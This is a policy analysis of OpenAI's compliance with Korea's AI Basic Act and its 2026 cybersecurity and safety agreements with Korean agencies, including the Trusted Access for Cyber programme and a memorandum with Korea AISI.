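OpenAI has not publicly explained why it had not reported a domestic representative. The available explanations come from MSIT and unnamed people in the industry, and they concern foreign AI companies in general.

The MSIT official who spoke to Son in May said companies were still working out details such as how much authority the representative should have. According to the official, the companies worried less about the penalty for a simple breach than about how complying with Korean law would affect their contracts and their position under international law. The official did not say which contracts or international rules.

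The point about authority has some merit. Because the representative's breaches count as the company's own, a representative's mistake over the safety results for the largest models could put the headquarters in breach. A company would reasonably want to decide who approves such a document before it names a representative. 이 also considers the role demanding, because the representative deals with the government on the headquarters' behalf. A law firm that only forwards letters would struggle to do that.

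But Anthropic faced the same law and had filed by May. It appointed a headquarters executive to answer for its Korean company, possibly to deal with the authority problem. OpenAI had just given its Korean subsidiary a formal role under the privacy law, supervised by headquarters. The tasks under the AI Basic Act are different, so OpenAI couldn't simply copy that arrangement, but it had a starting point.

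A simpler explanation, which people in the industry gave ZDNet Korea, is that the main foreign companies did not see the appointment as urgent because they had been discussing the Act with the government since before it took effect and had joined talks on improving it. This is plausible for OpenAI, which already had a memorandum with MSIT and a team in Seoul. Officials who could already reach the company would gain little from a form naming a contact.

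A domestic representative adds more for people without that access. MSIT regards the appointment as a minimum safeguard that lets regulators and users identify an official contact in Korea. Kim Jong-il, who heads the law firm Yoon & Yang's game centre, said at the seminar Inven Global covered that Korean companies using foreign AI services find it hard to reach a person when something goes wrong. The firm that builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's API is in that position, and it may need information from OpenAI to meet its own duties. Naming a representative on a website won't necessarily solve this, since Lee described representatives under other laws who answered the government quickly but sent users back to general customer service.

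Some in the industry also told ZDNet Korea that certain foreign companies were timing their reports around possible changes to the law. This can explain only part of the delay, because the bill they had in mind dates from May 2026, when the duty had already applied for about four months.

The flat fine of 20 million won, which MSIT is not yet collecting, gives companies little reason to hurry. A company worried about its contracts worldwide could consider even a small legal doubt more important than a fine of that size. With so little at stake, a company could also put off a routine filing simply because nobody was making it file.

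OpenAI's record under other Korean rules fits the second possibility at least as well. It changed its privacy representative one day before a fixed deadline. In 2026 it also made its first information security disclosure in Korea, after being added to the list of companies that must publish one. BizHankook's *OpenAI's First Information Security Disclosure* found that the company left out its security spending and the number of security staff. The duty under the AI Basic Act has applied since January, but OpenAI has not yet reached a date when it would be penalized for ignoring it. These are only two cases, and they do not rule out a real legal difficulty with the AI Basic Act.

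### Changes to the rule

Representative Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party and other members introduced the May 2026 bill. It would require companies to report any change of representative, give priority to Korean subsidiaries when choosing one, name a person in charge, and keep a permanent line of contact. The reporting rule would mostly put an existing requirement into the statute.

The bill gives OpenAI little reason to wait. It would not remove the duty to appoint a representative, and OpenAI would satisfy the bill's preference for subsidiaries by reporting its Korean subsidiary now. The bill would also weaken the argument that companies with subsidiaries fall outside Article 36, because a rule that they appoint the subsidiary assumes that they must appoint someone.

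The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, has commissioned a study of how the representative system should work. ZDNet Korea reported that the study would specify who must appoint a representative, what the representative does and how MSIT handles reports, and would suggest changes to the decree and ministry notices. The study would also compare Korea's privacy, network and e-commerce laws with rules in the EU, the United States and China. 이 notes that the EU's AI Act also requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint a representative.

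The study lends some support to the companies' complaint. If the government was still paying for research into the scope of the job half a year after the duty began, companies could fairly say that the details were unsettled. That uncertainty was a reason to ask MSIT for guidance, and perhaps to amend a report later, but a company could still file without waiting for the study, as Anthropic did.

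The rest of the Act is moving too. Members of the Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. None of those the article describes deals with the domestic representative, but several would affect OpenAI's other duties:

- Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would have developers apply machine-readable labels and the services built on their models apply labels that people can recognise.
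- Kim Woo-young's would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling.
- Kim Sung-won's would let the state designate and manage models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety.
- Jeon Jong-deok's would extend the high-impact category to AI that strongly influences job placement, the allocation of work and personnel management.

On 6 November, the presidential AI strategy committee adopted principles for AI legislation. 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that Assembly members had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four-year term. The committee wants ministries to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws, or their decrees, before proposing new ones. It makes exceptions for defence and national security, and possibly for fields such as AI data centres.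 For companies, the committee emphasises clarifying existing standards rather than adding duties, but it would support quick legislation if misuse of AI threatened people's lives or basic rights and existing law could not deal with the threat.

Specifying in the decree when a Korean subsidiary counts as the operator's place of business would fit these principles well. Cho's bill fits them less well because it would add a new duty to maintain a permanent contact system. However, the principles are a guide for ministries drafting laws, and Assembly members can still pass the bill.

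OpenAI also faces a representative rule under Korea's e-commerce law, which the Fair Trade Commission enforces. From 21 January 2027, large foreign online sellers and platforms must appoint a domestic representative. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, lists OpenAI among the companies covered. The rule applies to a company that had global sales of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, or averaged at least one million Korean users a month over that year's last three months. It can also apply to a company that is ordered to submit information and has broken the e-commerce law or harmed consumers, or seems likely to.

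The Fair Trade Commission met OpenAI, Alibaba and Temu on 28 October to explain its guidelines and hear their views. Its three-month grace period does not postpone the appointment of a domestic representative. An official said that companies that failed to comply would face immediate investigation, which is hard to reconcile with a grace period but is a firmer threat than MSIT has made. The representative will receive legal notices and handle consumer disputes, so appointing one will not fulfil the duty under the AI Basic Act.

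Kim Jong-il said at the seminar that foreign game companies were already working out how to combine their representatives under as many as five Korean laws. OpenAI faces a similar question for three roles, and its Korean subsidiary is the obvious candidate for all of them. The e-commerce deadline falls one day before MSIT's grace period could end.

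## Security and safety agreements with the Korean government, May to December 2026

OpenAI was much quicker to cooperate with the Korean government on security and safety than to complete its paperwork under the AI Basic Act. It offered Korean agencies its cybersecurity models and signed a memorandum with Korea AISI, neither of which the Act required, while MSIT was still waiting for the company to report a domestic representative.

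### The May meetings

On 18 May 2026, MSIT held a workshop with OpenAI on AI security. According to DigitalToday, the foreign ministry, the National Intelligence Service, the Financial Services Commission and Korea AISI also took part. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, demonstrated the security functions of its latest models and explained Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), the programme through which OpenAI lets vetted organisations use them.

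Jason Kwon met MSIT's second vice minister, Ryu Je-myeong, in Seoul on 26 May, as planned. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC* reported that Korea had formally joined GTAC, the government version of TAC, with the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) running the Korean side. It also reported that MSIT had asked OpenAI to work with Korea AISI on safety assessments and joint research, which OpenAI agreed to "actively review". The safety memorandum that followed in June therefore began as a request from MSIT.

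MSIT had reason to hurry because Korea lacked access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown software flaws. Anthropic was sharing the model only with members of Project Glasswing, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *OpenAI to expand Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to Korea* described Korea's efforts to join as stalled. OpenAI could offer Seoul something similar, and Kwon told reporters that OpenAI's computing capacity allowed broader access than Glasswing.

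Kwon announced the Korea Cyber Action Plan the next day, 27 May. The plan would give more government agencies, public institutions and companies in critical industries access to OpenAI's security models, according to MLex's summary of OpenAI's statement, *OpenAI launches Korea cyber action plan with expanded AI security access* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Partners with Korean Government to Launch "Korea Cyber Action Plan"* adds that OpenAI would provide briefings and demonstrations.

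The government's access to the latest models was not yet final on 27 May. Kwon said that day that OpenAI was "pretty close to finalizing access", and DigitalToday reported that Korean institutions still had to go through an authorisation process, although Ryu spoke of having "secured access". The institutions had probably finished the process by September, when OpenAI's Korean head referred to the government and KISA as existing partners.

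OpenAI also signed agreements that week with Korea Water Resources Corporation, on water disasters, and with Korea Technology Finance Corporation, on a system for evaluating companies' technology. Drinking water and loan assessment are on the Act's high-impact list, so high-impact duties could apply to either project, depending on what the finished system decides and how much people rely on it.

### Who gets access, and on what terms

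GTAC is for ministries and public institutions such as MSIT and KISA. Private companies use TAC, which BizHankook's *Why is OpenAI Launching a 'Cyber Defense Cooperation' with South Korea?* describes as a track for industries such as energy, finance and telecommunications. TAC had been running in Korea for about a month and a half when Kwon announced the plan. Kwon would not name the companies in talks to join.

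Members get a model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for working attack code for a published flaw, to check that a repair has worked. The ordinary GPT-5.5 blocks the request, while the version for approved defenders writes the code. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, will also run an authorised attack against a live target. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. At least in May, then, Korean agencies stood to gain permission more than extra capability. This is still useful because security teams often have to attack their own systems to find out whether they are safe.

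The terms that OpenAI publishes for TAC are strict:

- An applicant describes its organisation and intended use, then goes through an identity check that includes government-issued ID.
- Only its own staff may use the models, and only for authorised defensive work.
- It may not share its credentials, or sell access to the models' capabilities without OpenAI's written consent.
- It must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised use.
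- OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

GTAC members must also use the models to support an approved government mission, a government system, or infrastructure that the government has validated as protected. They can't use them for general corporate security or to develop commercial products. Both programmes charge by the amount of text the model processes, at prices each customer negotiates with OpenAI.

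Under these terms, OpenAI decides whether MSIT and KISA may keep using its security models, while MSIT enforces the AI Basic Act against OpenAI. If MSIT depended heavily on the models, it might hesitate to enter a public dispute with OpenAI. None of the accounts of the programme links access to enforcement, but MSIT's dependence would grow if the tools worked well.

GTAC also does little to help Korea check whether OpenAI's models are safe. Its terms cover defensive security work for a government mission, so KISA could use a model to find vulnerabilities in a ministry's network. The terms don't clearly cover testing the same model for bias in Korean or for dangerous medical advice.

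### The September extension

On 9 September, OpenAI Korea's general manager, Kim Kyoung-hoon, said at a press conference for the Seoul office's first anniversary that the company would open its Daybreak security partnership to private Korean firms. Daybreak is the wider initiative that includes TAC and GTAC. 박 (2026) reported in *오픈AI, 사이버 보안 접근권 '데이브레이크' 韓 기업 5개사 확대* that OpenAI would select at least five companies and give them access to models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. The headline refers to an expansion to five companies, but Kim was describing a plan. Lee (2026) also wrote in *OpenAI: AI agents take on bigger share of work at Korean firms* that OpenAI "plans to select" the partners.

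Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, announced on 8 September that it was Daybreak's first Korean pilot partner. The programme covers finding a flaw, confirming that it matters, writing a repair and checking that the repair worked. Samsung SDS will send engineers and security experts to customers' sites to do this work, according to *삼성SDS, 오픈AI·앤트로픽과 '기업 AX 동맹'* (최, 2026).

That makes Samsung SDS a different kind of member from a bank that protects its own network. The standard TAC terms allow only a member's own staff to use the models and forbid the member to sell the models' capabilities without consent, so the partner programme presumably gives Samsung SDS wider rights. Samsung SDS could bring the models' benefits to many firms that would never apply to OpenAI themselves, and OpenAI would then rely on it to judge which customers and jobs are legitimate.

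### The memorandum with Korea AISI

OpenAI and Korea AISI signed their memorandum on 17 June at the Seoul office of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The agreement extended OpenAI's October 2025 memorandum with MSIT to cover AI safety and followed two meetings that year between the second vice minister and senior OpenAI staff.

What is publicly known about the memorandum comes from the ministry's announcement. MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026) summarises three commitments. The two sides will share knowledge and good practice on methods and benchmarks for evaluating AI in high-risk sectors. They will also exchange technical information to develop evaluations that reflect the Korean language and Korean society, and work towards assessment standards that other countries can use.

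The Korean evaluations are probably the most useful part. A model can refuse a dangerous request in English but comply when the user rephrases it in Korean slang, and tests written by OpenAI's American staff may miss insults or scams that Koreans would recognise. Korea AISI's knowledge of that context complements OpenAI's knowledge of how its models behave under testing.

The announcement does not mention legal force or access to models before their release. Even a binding agreement would have had little to enforce because, as 김 reported for ZDNet Korea, the two sides left the specific tasks and schedule to later working-level talks. The US AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreement with OpenAI went further by setting up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.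 Korea AISI may still negotiate something similar.

Korea's terms are closer to Japan's. Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes a memorandum of 29 May to "explore opportunities for cooperation" and exchange views on evaluation. The Japanese wording is even more tentative than the Korean announcement's, but the memorandum also covers cybersecurity, which Korea handles separately through GTAC.

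MSIT signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 18 June, the day after the OpenAI signing. It lists specific things to evaluate, including misuse risks in a Korean context and autonomous AI agents, which the two sides would examine by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make them misbehave (박). As the ministry describes them, Anthropic's agreement is closer to a plan for testing models, while OpenAI's mostly concerns testing methods.

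### How the memorandum compares with Article 32

Article 32's safety duties cover some of the same ground as the memorandum, but the two work differently:

| | Memorandum, as announced | Article 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to test | OpenAI and Korea AISI, in later talks | The operator, which must identify and assess risks over the system's life cycle |
| What OpenAI must submit | No stated minimum | The results of its safety measures, to MSIT |
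| If OpenAI does not cooperate | No stated penalty | MSIT can order correction, and fine a company that defies the order up to 30 million won |
| If a model performs badly | No stated consequence | The operator must mitigate the risk |

During the grace period, OpenAI faces little immediate penalty under either Article 32 or the memorandum. After that, MSIT can enforce Article 32, but Korea AISI would have no obvious way to hold OpenAI to the memorandum if the company lost interest in it.

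The law is weaker than the memorandum in that it relies on the company to assess its own model. An official who has never tested a frontier model would struggle to tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. If Korea AISI learns how OpenAI runs its evaluations and develops its own Korean tests, it could help the ministry ask better questions about what companies submit.

None of the accounts of the memorandum treats it as meeting a legal duty. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*, comes closest by linking it to the Act's compute threshold. The reporter argues that Korea needs the leading developers' help to check how much compute they used, and hopes the agreement will provide it. This is sensible because outsiders can only estimate the figure, but the announced terms do not oblige OpenAI to disclose it.

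The same article calls the threshold a test for the Act's "transparency" duties, but the threshold applies to the safety duties. The article also reports that no current model has to comply. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, unless the model fails one of the Act's other two conditions, which the article does not argue.

OpenAI could reasonably include results from a joint Korean evaluation in an Article 32 submission, but it would still have to meet the article's other requirements. Its domestic representative would handle the submission, and OpenAI had not reported a representative by August.

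### What OpenAI asked for in the United States

On 5 June, less than two weeks before the signing in Seoul, OpenAI published a white paper arguing that companies' voluntary promises were not enough. It wanted US law to require safety evaluation and risk mitigation before the most advanced models are released, with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the main evaluator. 남 (2026), in *미 행정부 vs 오픈AI, 엇갈린 AI 규제 청사진…위험 판단-평가 방식 차이*, compared the paper with a White House order of the same day, under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to models up to 30 days before release.

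OpenAI opposed licensing, however. The white paper said the government could require an evaluation and recommend ways to reduce risks, but should not have the power to approve or block a release. It also called for independent audits, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

OpenAI's lobbying in Washington for compulsory testing does not necessarily conflict with the voluntary agreement it signed in Seoul. Korea already had a law that required risk assessment but not a licence, which is part of what OpenAI wanted from Congress. The law also addresses one of OpenAI's complaints about the White House order. OpenAI objected that if the National Security Agency kept its criteria secret, companies could not predict when a model would need extra review. Korea's compute threshold is public, although the law's other two conditions are vague.

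The larger difference is that OpenAI's American proposal would have a government body test models before release, whereas Article 32 leaves the assessment to the company and the memorandum does not promise Korea AISI any models to test. To match its American proposal in Korea, OpenAI would have to give Korea AISI early access to its models and accept an outside evaluation. The announced terms do not prevent this, and it would not require amending the Act.

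One practical argument against compulsory national tests is that a developer could face dozens of overlapping evaluations before each release if every country with a safety institute ran its own. OpenAI's white paper makes CAISI responsible for coordinating with international partners, and both Asian memorandums include the goal of assessments that work across borders. A shared test would save work, but it would need to include the Korean material that makes Korea AISI's contribution worthwhile.

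### Policy remarks in Seoul and the National Assembly

At the September press conference, Kim Kyoung-hoon, who represents OpenAI in Korea, said the government's support for Korean-built AI models was no threat to the company. Some in the industry expected free or cheap Korean services to take users from ChatGPT, and public bodies to favour domestic models for security reasons. Kim replied that the market needed both Korean and foreign models, and that public investment would train people and build suppliers that OpenAI could also use. He also said Korean cloud companies might one day host OpenAI's models (김, 2026, *오픈AI "K-AI 육성, 위협 아닌 기회…韓 클라우드와 협력 가능성 있어"*).

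Lee Sang-hyun, who leads OpenAI's Asia-Pacific policy work and represented the company at the Korea AISI signing, gave a keynote at an IT services conference in Seoul on 25 November. Lee argued that building data centres and models would not raise productivity until firms redesigned their work around AI, just as factories gained little from electricity until their owners reorganised them. Lee wanted more specialists outside the Seoul region to help local industries make these changes.

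Lee said in the speech that nobody can tell in advance exactly which tasks AI will get wrong, so each workplace must decide what to leave to AI and train people to catch plausible-looking mistakes. Much the same reasoning supports human oversight of high-impact AI, which the Act covers. But neither ZDNet Korea's report of the speech nor the reports of Kim's remarks mention the Act.

The 2026 agreements were with ministries, public agencies and companies, and accounts of them don't describe any meetings with members of the National Assembly. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI didn't talk to members, since a company can lobby them without announcing it and reports of a signing ceremony would have no reason to mention it. OpenAI had reason to talk to them, because MSIT can agree to share benchmarks, but only the Assembly can rewrite Article 32 or pass Kim Sung-won's bill on state management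 of dangerous models. A model that OpenAI trained to attack computer systems on request would be an obvious candidate for such management.
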